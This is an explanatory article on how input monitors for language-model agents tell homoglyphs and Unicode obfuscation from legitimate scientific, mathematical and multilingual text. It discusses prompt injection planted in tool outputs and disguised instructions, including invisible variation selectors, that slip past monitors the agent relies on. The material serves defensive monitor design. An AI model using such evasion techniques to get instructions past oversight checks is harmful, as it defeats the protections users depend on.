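# Telling legitimate specialist text from obfuscation in AI input monitors

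## What is an input monitor, and why do look-alike characters trouble it?

An input monitor is a filter that reads text before a language model agent uses it, and can pass, flag or block it. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as an email search, a web browser or a file reader, to carry out a task for someone step by step. Monitors exist because much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, some of whom write instructions meant for the agent. A few disguise those instructions with characters that resemble ordinary letters. Mathematicians, chemists and people writing in many of the world's languages use the same characters for ordinary purposes, so a monitor has to distinguish their text from disguised instructions.

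### What an agent reads, and where the monitor sits

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user states a task, the agent calls a tool, and the tool's output joins the agent's context, the text the model uses to decide its next step. That output may be an email, a calendar entry, a web page, a list of bank transactions or a file. The user wrote little of it. Whoever wrote the calendar entry or the product review controls part of what the model reads, and a model cannot tell by position alone whether a sentence is an instruction from its user or part of someone's document. When someone plants instructions in a tool's output, security researchers call it prompt injection.

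*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes the monitor as a gate between the tool and the agent, which intercepts the raw tool result before it enters the context and runs it through several detectors. The simplest detector is a keyword rule, which compares the text with a list of phrases or patterns. A small classifier, such as Meta's 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2, learns from labelled examples to give each text a score. A second language model can also check the text, following written instructions and returning a verdict. It takes more computation and time, which matters because the gate works on every tool call, and a delay of seconds each time would make an interactive agent unusable.

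Monitors can check the user's own messages too. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), a language model checks whether a user message is trying to manipulate the assistant's rules. It separately checks whether the content of a tool result works as a live instruction to the assistant. For tool results, the model also receives the user's latest request, because an odd sentence in a file may be what the user sent the agent to find.

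Input monitors differ in what they do after flagging text. In the set-up that *RAISED* (2026) describes, the agent receives only a one-line notice in place of any tool response that Prompt Guard 2 scores as unsafe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a rather different monitor in Claude Code, a programming agent. It scans file reads, web pages and other tool output and adds a warning to anything suspicious, but the agent still receives the text. A mistaken flag does much less damage in the second design.

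### One letter, several characters

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software uses for this, gives every character its own number, called a code point. The lowercase Latin letter a has the code point U+0061. Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian have a letter а with the code point U+0430, and most fonts draw it with the same glyph, or visible shape. The two letters are homoglyphs, which are different characters that look the same or nearly the same. Unicode 18.0, which the Unicode Consortium's blog announced in September 2026, has 172,808 characters, so homoglyphs are unavoidable.

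Unicode also assigns each character to a script, a writing system such as Latin, Greek or Cyrillic. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025), some scripts resemble one another because they share an ancestor or have borrowed letters. Sometimes the resemblance is accidental, since different scripts can easily arrive at simple shapes such as a line or circle independently. Characters that several scripts share, such as the comma and the digits 1, 2 and 3, have the value Common instead. So do many symbols that belong to a notation rather than a language, such as the mathematical double-struck capital 𝔸.

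Unicode gives look-alike letters separate numbers, which makes homoglyphs possible. The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* explains that an encoding based on appearance, in which every letter that looks like an "a" would share one number, would make many ordinary text-processing tasks convoluted or impossible. Sorting Russian words or picking a Cyrillic font, for example, depends on identifying which letters are Cyrillic.

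Some differences between code points need to be removed, and normalisation does this by rewriting text into a standard form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms, two of which produce composed characters. The first, NFC, splits composite characters into their parts, puts any accents in a fixed order, and then rejoins letter and accent wherever Unicode has a single code point for the pair. It removes only differences between codings of the same character, which should always look and behave alike. The second, NFKC, follows the same procedure but splits more characters and replaces those that differ from a plainer one in style, width or position, so that a superscript 9 becomes an ordinary 9.

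| Character | Code point | Script | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin a | U+0061 | Latin | a | a |
| Latin a followed by a separate circumflex | U+0061 U+0302 | Latin (the accent inherits it) | â, one code point | â, one code point |
| Mathematical double-struck 𝔸 | U+1D538 | Common | 𝔸 | A |
| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | Cyrillic | Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а |

The last row matters most for a monitor. Neither form turns the Cyrillic letter into the Latin one, because Unicode treats them as separate letters. To merge them, software needs a further step called folding, which replaces look-alike characters with the letters they resemble. NFKC already discards distinctions that a mathematician may have intended, and folding discards more.

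### Why the monitor and the model may disagree

A person reading an English word with a Cyrillic а in place of the Latin a does not notice the change, but a rule that compares code points will not match it to the usual spelling. A language model's reading is harder to predict. Models process text in chunks of characters called tokens, and an unexpected letter changes how the word is divided. The model may or may not still recover the word from context. Since the monitor and the agent are usually different programs with different training, one can understand a text that the other cannot.

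A disguised instruction gets through if the agent can read it but the monitor can't. The monitor also blocks legitimate text, such as a formula or a Russian surname, if it reacts to characters that the agent would have read easily.

Programs differ in this way even when nobody is attacking them. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) studied three tools that linguists use to count words in large collections of text. A human reader would count eight words in one short sentence containing emoji and homoglyphs, but one tool counted nine units and the other two each counted thirteen. Given a file of 8,160 different Latin and Common characters, one tool listed 7,272 distinct items and another, whose count depends on its settings, listed 2,000. Di Cristofaro also cites earlier research showing that homoglyphs can disrupt hate speech detection and machine translation.

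### Two errors, and who pays for them

A monitor that looks for disguised text can pass text that someone has disguised (missed obfuscation) or flag legitimate text (a false positive). Anthropic defines the matching rates for a related filter that judges an agent's actions. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous cases that the filter lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it blocks. In practice, lowering one rate tends to raise the other.

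The first error harms the user, whose money or files the agent may be handling, and anyone else whose data the agent can reach. The second also harms the user, because the task stops or continues without something it needed. In an example from Liu, a banking tool reported that a password had been updated, and PIGuard, an openly available detector, gave that message the highest possible injection score. A system that drops flagged outputs would have failed the task although nothing malicious had happened. Across the fifteen detectors in the study, false-positive rates on harmless tool outputs ranged from zero to over 90%. The second error also harms the person who wrote the text, such as a job applicant who may have no way of finding out that their CV never reached the agent.

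The chance of at least one error grows with the length of a task. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and a task involves reading twenty of them, about 18% of such tasks will include at least one false flag, assuming the errors fall at random. But errors caused by a text's subject or language do not fall at random, and an average rate doesn't show how much they vary between users. A user who reads English news may never meet one, while a chemist working through a folder of her own papers may meet one in every file.

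False alarms are a bigger problem because disguised instructions are rare. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 texts, ten contain a disguised instruction. A monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the remaining texts raises nine correct alarms and about a hundred false ones. Liu compares detectors at a fixed, low false-positive rate because a monitor that screens every tool output processes far more harmless text than hostile text.

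### A character carries no mark of intent

More accurate reading would reduce both errors, but the main difficulty would remain, because a character's code point doesn't show why somebody typed it. U+0430, for example, identifies only the small Cyrillic letter a. That letter is correct spelling in a Russian sentence, but inside an English word it may be a disguise or a slip by someone who switches between keyboard layouts.

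A look-alike string may also be a quotation. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), the standard for detecting look-alikes, prints the word "paypal" with Cyrillic letters in it as an example. *Source Code Handling* (Davis, 2023), an article by a co-founder of the Consortium, does the same. An agent summarising either page will read the kind of string that a look-alike check is meant to catch, so a monitor that blocks every such string will also block public explanations of the problem.

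Evidence of intent therefore has to come from the character's context: the neighbouring letters, the language of the passage, the source of the text, and any request it contains once deciphered. This evidence is circumstantial, and a hostile writer can manipulate some of it.

### Identifiers and running text

The problem is easier when the text is an identifier, a short string that names one thing, such as a domain name, a user name or a variable in a program. Intent matters less here, because people will confuse two domain names that look the same whatever the second owner intended, so the resemblance is itself a reason to act. There is also often a known string to compare the identifier with. MITRE's *Homoglyph Detection*, an entry in a public catalogue of computer defences, describes checking whether a string imitates a trusted one, as "goooogle.com" imitates "google.com". Even with this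 check, according to the entry, legitimate companies with invented names could set off many false positives. But someone whose preferred user name is refused can usually choose another.

Running text (the prose, tables and formulas of ordinary documents) has none of these advantages. There is no trusted original to compare a paragraph with, and its author cannot be expected to pick different letters. Mixing scripts is also normal, and the Unicode Consortium notes that Latin letters are quite common in text that is mainly in another script. Scientific notation uses characters outside their usual settings. The Unicode Consortium cautions programmers that the script values assigned to characters do not reflect such uses, but that software must still support them where they are required.

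Davis recounts that the Consortium began work on look-alikes in 2004 with web addresses and other identifiers, and took up program source code after researchers showed in 2021 that code could look safe to a human reviewer but contain hidden traps. In both cases the published rules protect a person who judges characters by shape, whereas a monitor protects a model that receives code points and has different weaknesses.

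In its security standard, the Unicode Consortium writes that keeping a character out of identifiers does not affect its use in "general text in documents". Its advice on email applies this distinction within a single address. The part before the @ sign must respect a chosen limit on mixing scripts, while the quoted display name next to it may mix scripts freely and include emoji. A monitor that screens an incoming email receives a couple of such addresses and then the whole message, for which the Consortium set no such limit.

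## How do Unicode's tables and script rules decide that text is suspicious?

The rules for email addresses come from Unicode Technical Standard 39, which also explains how software can detect look-alikes. The current version, 18.0.0, is dated 27 August 2026 and replaces version 17.0.0 of September 2025. ICU, a software library that many companies use to handle the world's languages, moved to Unicode 18 in October, according to the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026).

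The standard contains a table for comparing two strings by appearance, a test for whether a single string mixes scripts, and a list of characters that are reasonably safe in identifiers. The Consortium designed all three for identifiers, so how well they suit an input monitor depends on what each one measures.

### Comparing two strings by their skeletons

A skeleton is an internal form of a string, in which a representative character stands in for everything that looks like it. Two strings are confusable if and only if they have the same skeleton. For text that runs from left to right, the Unicode Consortium defines the procedure in four steps:

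1. Decompose the string with NFD, a normalisation form that splits composite characters into letter and accent, as NFC does, but leaves them apart.
2. Delete every "default-ignorable" character. These characters normally have no visible shape of their own.
3. Replace each remaining character with its representative from a data file called confusables.txt. A character that the file does not list represents itself.
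4. Apply NFD again, in case the replacements need splitting or their accents need reordering.

The standard's "paypal" example compares the word in Latin letters with a version in which both a's are the Cyrillic а (U+0430). The first two steps change nothing, because neither string has accented letters to split or invisible characters to delete. The third step uses confusables.txt to replace each Cyrillic а with a Latin a, and the fourth changes nothing. Both strings end up as the same six Latin letters, so they are confusable.

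A representative can be longer than the character it replaces. For instance, the ligature œ becomes an o followed by an e. A representative can also be a different type of character. The digit 1 becomes a lower-case l, so "Circ1e" has the same skeleton as "Circle".

The second step works for comparing visible shapes because an invisible character does not change how a name looks, but a language model still receives that character. The Unicode Consortium's announcement of Unicode 18.0 noted that attackers can use sequences of invisible characters called variation selectors against AI applications. The Consortium now recommends that software make irregular uses of these characters visible. A monitor that examined only skeletons would miss them because they would already have been deleted.

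Hebrew and Arabic text needs preparation before the four steps because computers store the characters in a different order from the one shown on screen. The software first puts the string in display order and swaps mirrored symbols such as < and >. The result can depend on the direction of the surrounding paragraph. The Unicode Consortium gives an example of two short strings, each with a capital letter, a digit, an angle bracket and a Hebrew letter, that look alike in a left-to-right paragraph but clearly different in a right-to-left one.

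Skeletons can also change between versions of Unicode, because the Consortium may give a character a new representative. A program that stores skeletons therefore has to recompute them after each update.

### Working out which scripts a string belongs to

A skeleton comparison needs two strings, but a monitor checking an email usually has only one. The script test works on a single string. It starts from a property called Script_Extensions, the set of scripts in which people use a given character. Most letters have only one script, such as Latin for a and Cyrillic for а. The Japanese sign 〆 has three: Han (Chinese characters), Hiragana and Katakana.

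Some languages normally combine scripts. A Japanese sentence may contain Han, Hiragana and Katakana, and a test that counted scripts would flag nearly all Japanese text. The standard therefore adds codes for whole writing systems to each character's set, which produces the character's *augmented script set*:

- Han characters gain Jpan (Japanese), Kore (Korean), Hanb (Han with Bopomofo, a set of phonetic signs for Chinese) and Hntl (Traditional Han with Latin).
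- Hiragana and Katakana gain Jpan.
- Hangul, the Korean alphabet, gains Kore.
- Bopomofo gains Hanb.
- Latin letters gain Hntl.
- Common characters, and accents that inherit their script from the letter before them, receive ALL, the set of every script.

The *resolved script set* of a string is whatever all its characters have in common. If A(c) is the augmented script set of a character c, then a string of characters c₁, c₂, …, cₙ has the resolved script set

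R = A(c₁) ∩ A(c₂) ∩ … ∩ A(cₙ).

A string is mixed-script if its resolved set, R, is empty, and single-script otherwise. The Unicode Consortium concedes that "single-script" may confuse people, because R can contain several scripts for such a string. For example, it contains five for the Japanese word 〆切 ("deadline").

Version 18.0 adds the code Hntl for Hokkien, a Chinese language, written in a mix of Chinese characters and Latin letters. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Hokkien Hàn-lô writing systems to translatewiki.net* (2025) describes this system as widely used in Taiwan and dates the code's registration to April 2025. A draft of the release notes, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026), lists only a clarified term and the removal of outdated text as changes to the security standard, but the new code also changes which strings count as mixed-script. Under the Unicode Consortium's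 2025 rules, a Latin letter had the script set {Latn}, which shared nothing with a Han character's set, so any string that combined them was mixed-script. Both sets now contain Hntl, so the same string is single-script.

The change affects much more than Hokkien, because the script value Han does not distinguish traditional characters from simplified ones, or between Chinese languages. A Beijing company with a Latin letter in its name therefore benefits too. Until all software is updated, two monitors that follow the standard correctly can give different results for that name.

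### The "Circle" table

To show how the test works, the Unicode Consortium applies it to six versions of the word "Circle" and two Japanese strings.

| String | Characters | Resolved script set | Single-script? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | All Latin | {Latn, Hntl} | Yes |
| СігсӀе | All Cyrillic | {Cyrl} | Yes |
| Сirсlе | Three Cyrillic, three Latin | Empty | No |
| Circ1e | Latin, with the digit 1 for l | {Latn, Hntl} | Yes |
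| C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | Latin C, then five mathematical sans-serif letters | {Latn, Hntl} | Yes |
| 𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | All mathematical sans-serif letters | ALL | Yes |
| 〆切 | A sign shared by three scripts, then a Han character | {Hani, Hanb, Hntl, Jpan, Kore} | Yes |
| ねガ | Hiragana, then Katakana | {Jpan} | Yes |

Only the third string fails. Its Cyrillic letters have the set {Cyrl}, its Latin letters have {Latn, Hntl}, and the two sets do not overlap. The second string looks just as much like the English word, but it passes because all its letters belong to one script. The fourth passes because digits are Common.

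The mathematical versions pass for the same reason as the digit. Their letters are Common, so each has the set ALL, which cannot narrow an intersection. In the fifth string, the Latin C alone determines the result. The sixth contains only Common letters, so it is compatible with every script in Unicode.

The test therefore checks only whether a string combines letters from writing systems that do not normally go together. It cannot detect a look-alike from the same script, a word spelled entirely in another script, or any substitution that uses Common characters. Mathematicians' styled letters are Common characters, so they never trigger the test by themselves. This helps mathematicians, but it also means a monitor cannot use the test to tell a formula from an ordinary English word written in mathematical letters.

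### Three classes of confusable pairs

The standard combines the two methods to sort confusable pairs of strings into classes. The two strings must have the same skeleton, and their resolved script sets then determine the pair's class.

| Class | Further condition | The standard's example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-script confusables | The resolved script sets have at least one member in common | "ljeto", Croatian for "summer", with l and j as two characters or as the single character U+01C9 |
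| Mixed-script confusables | The resolved script sets have no member in common | "paypal" in Latin, and with two Cyrillic а's |
| Whole-script confusables | The sets have no member in common, and each string is single-script | "scope" in Latin, and entirely in Cyrillic |

Every confusable pair is either single-script or mixed-script, and whole-script confusables are a special case of mixed-script ones. The names are easy to misread because they describe pairs rather than individual strings. For example, "scope" and its Cyrillic lookalike are mixed-script confusables, even though each string uses only one script.

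The all-Latin and all-Cyrillic versions of "Circle" are whole-script confusables. The all-Latin version and the one with a digit are single-script confusables. So are the all-Latin version and the one in mathematical letters, because ALL includes Latin. The Consortium therefore puts a word in mathematical letters and its plain version in the same class as the two Croatian spellings.

The standard's examples also include ordinary words. "Ljeto" is correct Croatian whether the "lj" is encoded as one character or two, and a file may contain the one-character version simply because of the software that produced it. Whole-script pairs also arise by chance, without any attempt at imitation. For example, the Russian word сор ("litter") has the same skeleton as the English "cop".

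### Six restriction levels

The Unicode Consortium defines six restriction levels for the many programs that need something between banning all mixtures of scripts and allowing every one. Each level accepts everything that the stricter levels accept. A string's level is the strictest one whose test it passes.

| Level | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | Every character is one of the 128 in ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and symbols | Circle |
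| 2. Single Script | The resolved script set is not empty | "scope" in Cyrillic |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Latin may appear with the scripts of Japanese, with those of Korean, or with Han and Bopomofo | Latin with Hiragana |
| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Latin may appear with any one other script in widespread everyday use, except Cyrillic and Greek | Latin with Thai |
| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Scripts may mix freely, but all characters must be on the program's list of permitted characters | Ωmega, Teχ, Toys-Я-Us |
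| 6. Unrestricted | Characters may come from outside that list | "Circle" in mathematical letters |

The disguised "paypal" is classified at level 5. All its characters are on the permitted list, so the string is not Unrestricted. It contains non-ASCII characters, which rules out level 1, and its resolved script set is empty, which rules out level 2. The procedure then sets aside the Latin letters and checks the remaining letters, which are Cyrillic. Level 3 fails because Cyrillic is not part of the Japanese, Korean or Bopomofo combinations, and level 4 explicitly excludes it.

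The same calculation puts Toys-Я-Us at level 5. A monitor that flagged everything above level 4 would stop both the imitation of a payment company and the name of a toy shop, and it could not use the level to tell them apart. Excluding Cyrillic and Greek makes sense for new user names because they share many letter shapes with Latin, but it also applies the strictest treatment to the script of a Greek engineer or a Bulgarian accountant who writes partly in English.

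The mathematical "Circle" is an example of level 6 under the Consortium's own permitted list. If a program has no such list, the first step of the calculation never applies, and the same text counts as Single Script, level 2.

The standard also tests for mixed number systems, because some digits in one system resemble different digits in another. The Bengali 4, for example, looks like an 8. Software finds the zero for each digit's number system, and if it finds more than one distinct zero, the string mixes systems. Only ordinary decimal digits should appear in identifiers. The standard's sample program raises an error for any other kind of number, such as the fraction ½ or the superscript in "m²".

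### Characters outside the General Security Profile

The Unicode Consortium's General Security Profile marks each character as Allowed or Restricted. Allowed characters mostly come from scripts in widespread everyday use, with a few additions such as the raised dot that Catalan needs inside words. Any character missing from the profile's data file is Restricted by default.

A second property gives the reason or reasons a character is restricted. The Unicode Consortium restricts characters that are invisible, deprecated or obsolete, those that NFKC would replace with something else, and those that do not qualify for ordinary identifiers. Another reason, called Technical, covers characters with specialised uses. Circled digits such as ① are restricted because they are technical, they do not qualify for identifiers, and NFKC replaces them. The mathematical sans-serif letters are restricted because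 NFKC replaces them.

Scherer and Hadley (2026) confirm in *UTC #186 properties feedback & recommendations* that the profile leaves out a further set of mathematical characters that some compilers now accept in variable names. They expect projects with high security needs to disallow these characters. Their document covers the work of the Unicode group that looks after character properties and algorithms.

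The same report turns down two requests from PANDI, the registry for Indonesia's .id domain names, and its partners for a better classification of the Balinese and Buginese scripts. Several million people speak Buginese, but the group found only one website, with a small number of pages, that used the script for its main text. It kept Buginese among the excluded scripts and Balinese among those of limited use. PANDI had argued that the classification hinders adoption of the script. Scherer and Hadley call this a misunderstanding, since a script can come into general use without being recommended for security-sensitive identifiers. Their answer holds only if programmers limit the profile to identifiers. A monitor that applied it to web pages would treat every Buginese letter on that site as suspicious.

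Other parts of the standard also use ordinary usage as the benchmark. In its rules for certain invisible joining characters, which Persian and Sinhala need for correct spelling, the Unicode Consortium tells designers to support "modern, customary usage", such as that found in newspapers, journals, street signs, place names and company names. The definition explicitly excludes technical and academic usage such as mathematical expressions, along with archaic scripts and liturgical texts. This limit is reasonable for names that the public has to recognise, but a research assistant receives largely the kinds of text it excludes.

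### How the Consortium built the table

Confusables.txt contains about 6,565 mappings, according to the developer paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The Unicode Consortium gathered the candidates from several sources. Erik van der Poel ran a program over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs in the same font, and Mark Davis later did the same for Windows and Macintosh fonts. Volunteers from Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies contributed lists, and some of these volunteers were native speakers of languages with different writing systems. The Consortium also drew on Unicode's compatibility mappings, which NFKC uses to turn styled characters into plain ones.

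It then checked the candidates in common fonts, especially those that operating systems use for menus and address bars. It removed a pair only if the two characters were always distinct at common sizes, whether in the same font or in different ones. A pair that a reader could confuse in just one font therefore stayed in the table for all fonts.

The Consortium then enlarged the table further by applying *transitive closure*, which means that if X is confusable with Y, and Y with Z, then X counts as confusable with Z, whether or not anyone would mistake X for Z. This links the Coptic letter ⲥ to the Latin c through a Greek form of sigma. It also links i to the dotless ı, which are separate letters in Turkish. The two look the same with an acute accent, because the accent replaces the dot, so the table treats them as equivalent everywhere, including in words without accents, where a reader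 can see the difference.

The Unicode Consortium accepts these oddities because scoring how closely two characters resemble each other, though more accurate, would need much more computation and better data. With transitive closure, each group of look-alikes can have one representative, so a program can compare strings by looking up each character once. As a result, the test "may be overly inclusive", according to the standard.

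New entries can be added to solve specific problems. Scherer and Hadley describe how contributors to a Unicode database of language data sometimes typed a danda, the vertical stroke that ends a sentence in Hindi and several other languages, where the database's syntax required the symbol |. The maintainers asked for dandas to be added to the table as look-alikes of |. The table already groups | with the lower-case l, so through transitive closure dandas now have l as their representative. This helps people who edit that database, but a monitor that flagged any character with a representative other than itself would flag the end of nearly every Hindi sentence.

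The table also has gaps. In 2018 and 2019 David Corbett, a frequent contributor, suggested many additional pairs. The group worked through the most urgent ones, those in which both sides are Allowed in identifiers, only in time for the January 2026 report. The resulting 23 new lines mostly concern scripts of South and Southeast Asia, such as Thaana, Sinhala, Lao and Khmer. The Unicode Consortium says that the complex scripts of these regions need special attention, and that it has not prioritized scripts of limited use. The table also misses some lookalikes because each line starts from a single character. For example, the Tamil word *shri* has two spellings that look identical on some very common platforms, but the table does not capture them because they differ in a whole sequence of characters.

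The table is also limited by whom it is meant to protect. In 2025 the Unicode Consortium still said that collecting data on "gatekeeper-confusable" strings was not a current goal. To judge by the name, these are strings that would get past a gatekeeper, such as a filter, but need not deceive a human reader. Such strings are much closer to a monitor's problem than imitation domain names are. The 2026 version no longer contains the statement, but its main aim is still to cover characters allowed in identifiers.

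### Why ordinary words fail the broader tests

A monitor rarely has a second string for comparison, but the standard defines tests for whether a single string could be confused with another. The Unicode Consortium warns, with examples, that these tests are likely to flag large numbers of legitimate strings.

The whole-script version starts with every string that has the same skeleton as the string being tested. It discards those whose resolved script sets overlap with the tested string's set, and returns a positive result if any single-script string is left. The English words "scope" and "circle" both test positive even though nobody has disguised them, because all their letters happen to have Cyrillic look-alikes.

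The mixed-script version is broader because the look-alike string does not have to be in a single script, so one replaceable letter is enough. The real "paypal" fails because a version with a Cyrillic а exists. The standard's examples include Cyrillic look-alikes for the Latin letters a, c, e, i, l, o, p, r and s. Nearly all English words of more than a few letters contain at least one of these, so this test would flag almost every English sentence.

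For domain names, the Unicode Consortium suggests also checking which scripts the possible lookalikes belong to and where the name appears. The Latin "circle" is appropriate in circle.com, and its Cyrillic lookalike is appropriate under the Cyrillic ending .рф. A browser might warn the user if either appeared under the other's ending. The Consortium treats a match as one factor among several when a program looks up a name, but as grounds for refusal, subject to appeal, when someone registers one. Running text has no ending like .com to show which script to expect, but the language of the surrounding sentence can partly indicate it.

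A monitor could also use the table to convert all incoming text to skeletons and then search them for forbidden phrases. But the Unicode Consortium says that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". A skeleton can mix scripts, because some letters of a Russian word have Latin representatives and others do not. The representatives were also chosen for comparing shapes, without regard to meaning. Giving an agent skeletons in place of the original text would turn a dose of "11 mg" into "ll rng", because the table maps the digit 1 to the letter l, and m to rn.

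## Which legitimate scientific and multilingual text looks like obfuscation?

Unicode's script rules class the name NF-κB as mixed-script text, like "paypal" with two Cyrillic letters, because three of its letters are Latin and one is Greek. NF-κB is a group of proteins that switch genes on and off, and a paper on inflammation may name it dozens of times. Other ordinary text triggers other rules. The subscript in H₂O is not on the list of characters permitted in identifiers, some Persian words contain an invisible character, and the symbol for a microgram can be encoded in two ways that look the same.

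A monitor that applies the restriction levels to documents has to split the text into words first. Spaces are not allowed in identifiers, so the procedure would otherwise put any complete sentence, even one in plain English, at level 6, Unrestricted.

### Names and words that mix scripts

The hyphen in NF-κB has the script value Common, so only the letters affect the result. N, F and B each have the script set {Latn, Hntl}, and κ has {Grek}. These sets don't overlap, so the resolved script set is empty.

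All five characters are on the permitted list, because the profile makes an exception for the hyphen, as it does for the Catalan dot, so the name is not level 6. It fails levels 1 to 4 for the same reasons as the disguised "paypal", with Greek in place of Cyrillic, so it is also level 5, Minimally Restrictive.

Typesetting NF-κB with a non-breaking hyphen (U+2011) moves the name up another level, to Unrestricted. The hyphen keeps the name from splitting at the end of a line, but it is outside the profile because NFKC would replace it.

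The protein TNF-α and β-carotene are also at level 5. Unicode's table lists α as a look-alike of the Latin a, so TNF-α has the same skeleton as "TNF-a". A check for swapped letters would flag the α, although the Greek letter is the correct spelling.

Dictionaries mix two scripts when they show pronunciation in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which takes most of its letters from Latin and a few from Greek. The transcription of "think" is /θɪŋk/, with a Greek theta followed by three Latin letters.

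Mathematicians occasionally use the Cyrillic Ш, the Japanese の and the Chinese 中 as symbols, according to *Unicode Support for Mathematics* (Beeton, Freytag and Sargent, 2017), an edition of Unicode Technical Report 25. Number theorists, for example, write Ш(E) for a group attached to a curve E. The Ш is the first letter of the mathematician Shafarevich's name in Russian, so the expression mixes Cyrillic and Latin letters.

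Many languages also build words around Latin abbreviations. The table gives the results for some everyday examples under Unicode 18.0.

| Word | Language and meaning | Resolved script set | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB-кабель | Russian, "USB cable" | Empty | 5 |
| Tシャツ | Japanese, "T-shirt" | Empty | 3 |
| PC방 | Korean, "internet café" | Empty | 3 |
| 卡拉OK | Chinese, "karaoke" | {Hntl} | 2 |

All four words come from the same habit of using Latin abbreviations, but a monitor that flagged everything above level 4 would flag only the Russian one. Before Unicode 18.0, the Chinese word was also at level 3.

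The position of the script change helps somewhat in judging a word. In USB-кабель the scripts change at the hyphen, and each side is a complete word or abbreviation in its own script, whereas in the disguised "paypal" the scripts alternate within a single word. But a rule that allows script changes only at hyphens would still flag Tシャツ, which has no hyphen, and NF-κB, where the Greek letter is right next to a Latin one.

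### Characters outside the identifier profile

H₂O passes the script test because H and O are Latin and the subscript ₂ (U+2082) is Common, which gives a resolved script set of {Latn, Hntl}. But the subscript is outside the profile, because NFKC would replace it with an ordinary 2. The procedure for restriction levels checks the profile first, so it classifies H₂O as Unrestricted (level 6), one level above the imitation of a payment company. With an ordinary 2, the formula would be ASCII-Only (level 1).

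Unicode does not classify the subscript as a decimal digit either. A draft of the next edition of *Unicode Support for Mathematics* (Beeton, Carlisle and colleagues, 2025) explains that this prevents simple programs from reading 2³ as 23. Unicode treats the superscripts in ¹⁴C, the carbon isotope archaeologists use for dating, the same way.

Mathematics uses whole alphabets that are outside the profile. Besides the plain Latin alphabet, Unicode has thirteen styled ones, including bold, italic, script, Fraktur and double-struck. The draft lists typical uses: italic letters for variables, double-struck letters for sets, bold for vectors and bold italic for matrices. The style is therefore part of the symbol. The 2017 edition illustrates this with a formula from physics:

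ℋ = ∫𝑑𝜏(𝜖𝐸² + 𝜇𝐻²)

The script ℋ is the Hamiltonian, the total energy of an electromagnetic field, and the italic 𝐻 is the field's magnetic part. If both were written as a plain H, a mathematician would read the formula as an equation with H as its unknown.

Most of the styled letters are in one block, from U+1D400 to U+1D7FF. Another 24 are in an older block, because Unicode included them before it added the rest. These include the script ℋ, the double-struck ℝ for the real numbers, and the italic ℎ, which physicists use for Planck's constant. An exception that covered only the main block would accept every italic Latin letter in a formula except ℎ.

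Mathematicians seldom spell words in these letters. Adjacent variables usually mean multiplication, so Beeton and colleagues recommend ordinary letters when a variable's name is a whole word, as in "distance = rate × time". They intend the styled letters only for mathematical and technical notation. An English sentence written in them is therefore odd but not necessarily hostile, since people also decorate social media posts this way. The 2017 edition itself has the word 𝑈𝑛𝑖𝑐𝑜𝑑𝑒 in mathematical italics, apparently by accident, in a sentence about conformance.

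Arabic mathematical notation has six styles of its own, including "tailed", "stretched" and "looped". Arabic letters ordinarily change shape to fit their neighbours, but a variable has to keep one shape, so Unicode encodes these forms separately. It gives them the script value Arabic, but gives styled Latin letters the value Common. An expression that combines one of the Arabic forms with a Latin variable is therefore mixed-script, while the equivalent expression in styled Latin letters would pass a mixed-script check.

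Formal proofs are even denser with symbols. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. The statement that a sequence *a* converges to a limit L looks like this in Lean:

∀ ε > 0, ∃ N, ∀ n ≥ N, |a n - L| < ε

The signs for "for all", "there exists" and "at least" are outside the profile. Lean files also use ℕ for the natural numbers, angle brackets for grouping, Greek letters for types, and subscripts in names such as h₁. Most of these characters belong to the Common script or stand alone, so the script test seldom flags them, but a check against the profile would flag nearly every line.

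Some symbols have no standard code point, because mathematicians keep inventing notation and Unicode encodes a new symbol only once it is established. Until then, authors can use the Private Use Areas, ranges of code points whose meaning depends on an agreement between the people exchanging the text. The same code point may be a new operator in one paper and a company logo in another document, so a monitor without access to the agreement cannot determine what the character represents.

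### Look-alikes that are both correct

Several scientific symbols have two code points for historical reasons. The micro sign µ (U+00B5) comes from older character sets that Unicode had to support, and many European keyboards can type it directly. Beeton and colleagues prefer the Greek letter μ (U+03BC), but they tell programmers to recognise both. The two spellings of a microgram look alike and set off different rules:

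| Written form | Code point of the first or last symbol | Resolved script set | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| µg, with the micro sign | U+00B5 | {Latn, Hntl} | 6 |
| μg, with the Greek letter mu | U+03BC | Empty | 5 |
| ∆T, with the increment sign | U+2206 | {Latn, Hntl} | 6 |
| ΔT, with the Greek letter delta | U+0394 | Empty | 5 |
| kΩ, with the Greek letter omega | U+03A9 | Empty | 5 |

The micro sign has the Unicode script value Common, so µg passes the mixed-script test, but the profile does not permit the character. The Greek letter mu is permitted, but combining it with the Latin g makes the unit mixed-script. NFKC normalisation replaces the micro sign with mu, so a monitor that applies NFKC before checking for mixed scripts would flag µg even when the original text used the micro sign.

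The increment sign and the capital delta can both stand for a change in temperature, but no normalisation form merges them. Unicode keeps them separate because one is an operator and the other a letter, and both can occur in the same document.

The ohm sign (U+2126) is simpler because it is canonically equivalent to the Greek omega, so even NFC replaces it. The symbol for kilohm, kΩ, mixes Latin and Greek whichever character the author typed. NFC also turns the kelvin sign (U+212A) and the angstrom sign (U+212B) into an ordinary K and Å, but these are Latin letters, so they cause no problem for the script test.

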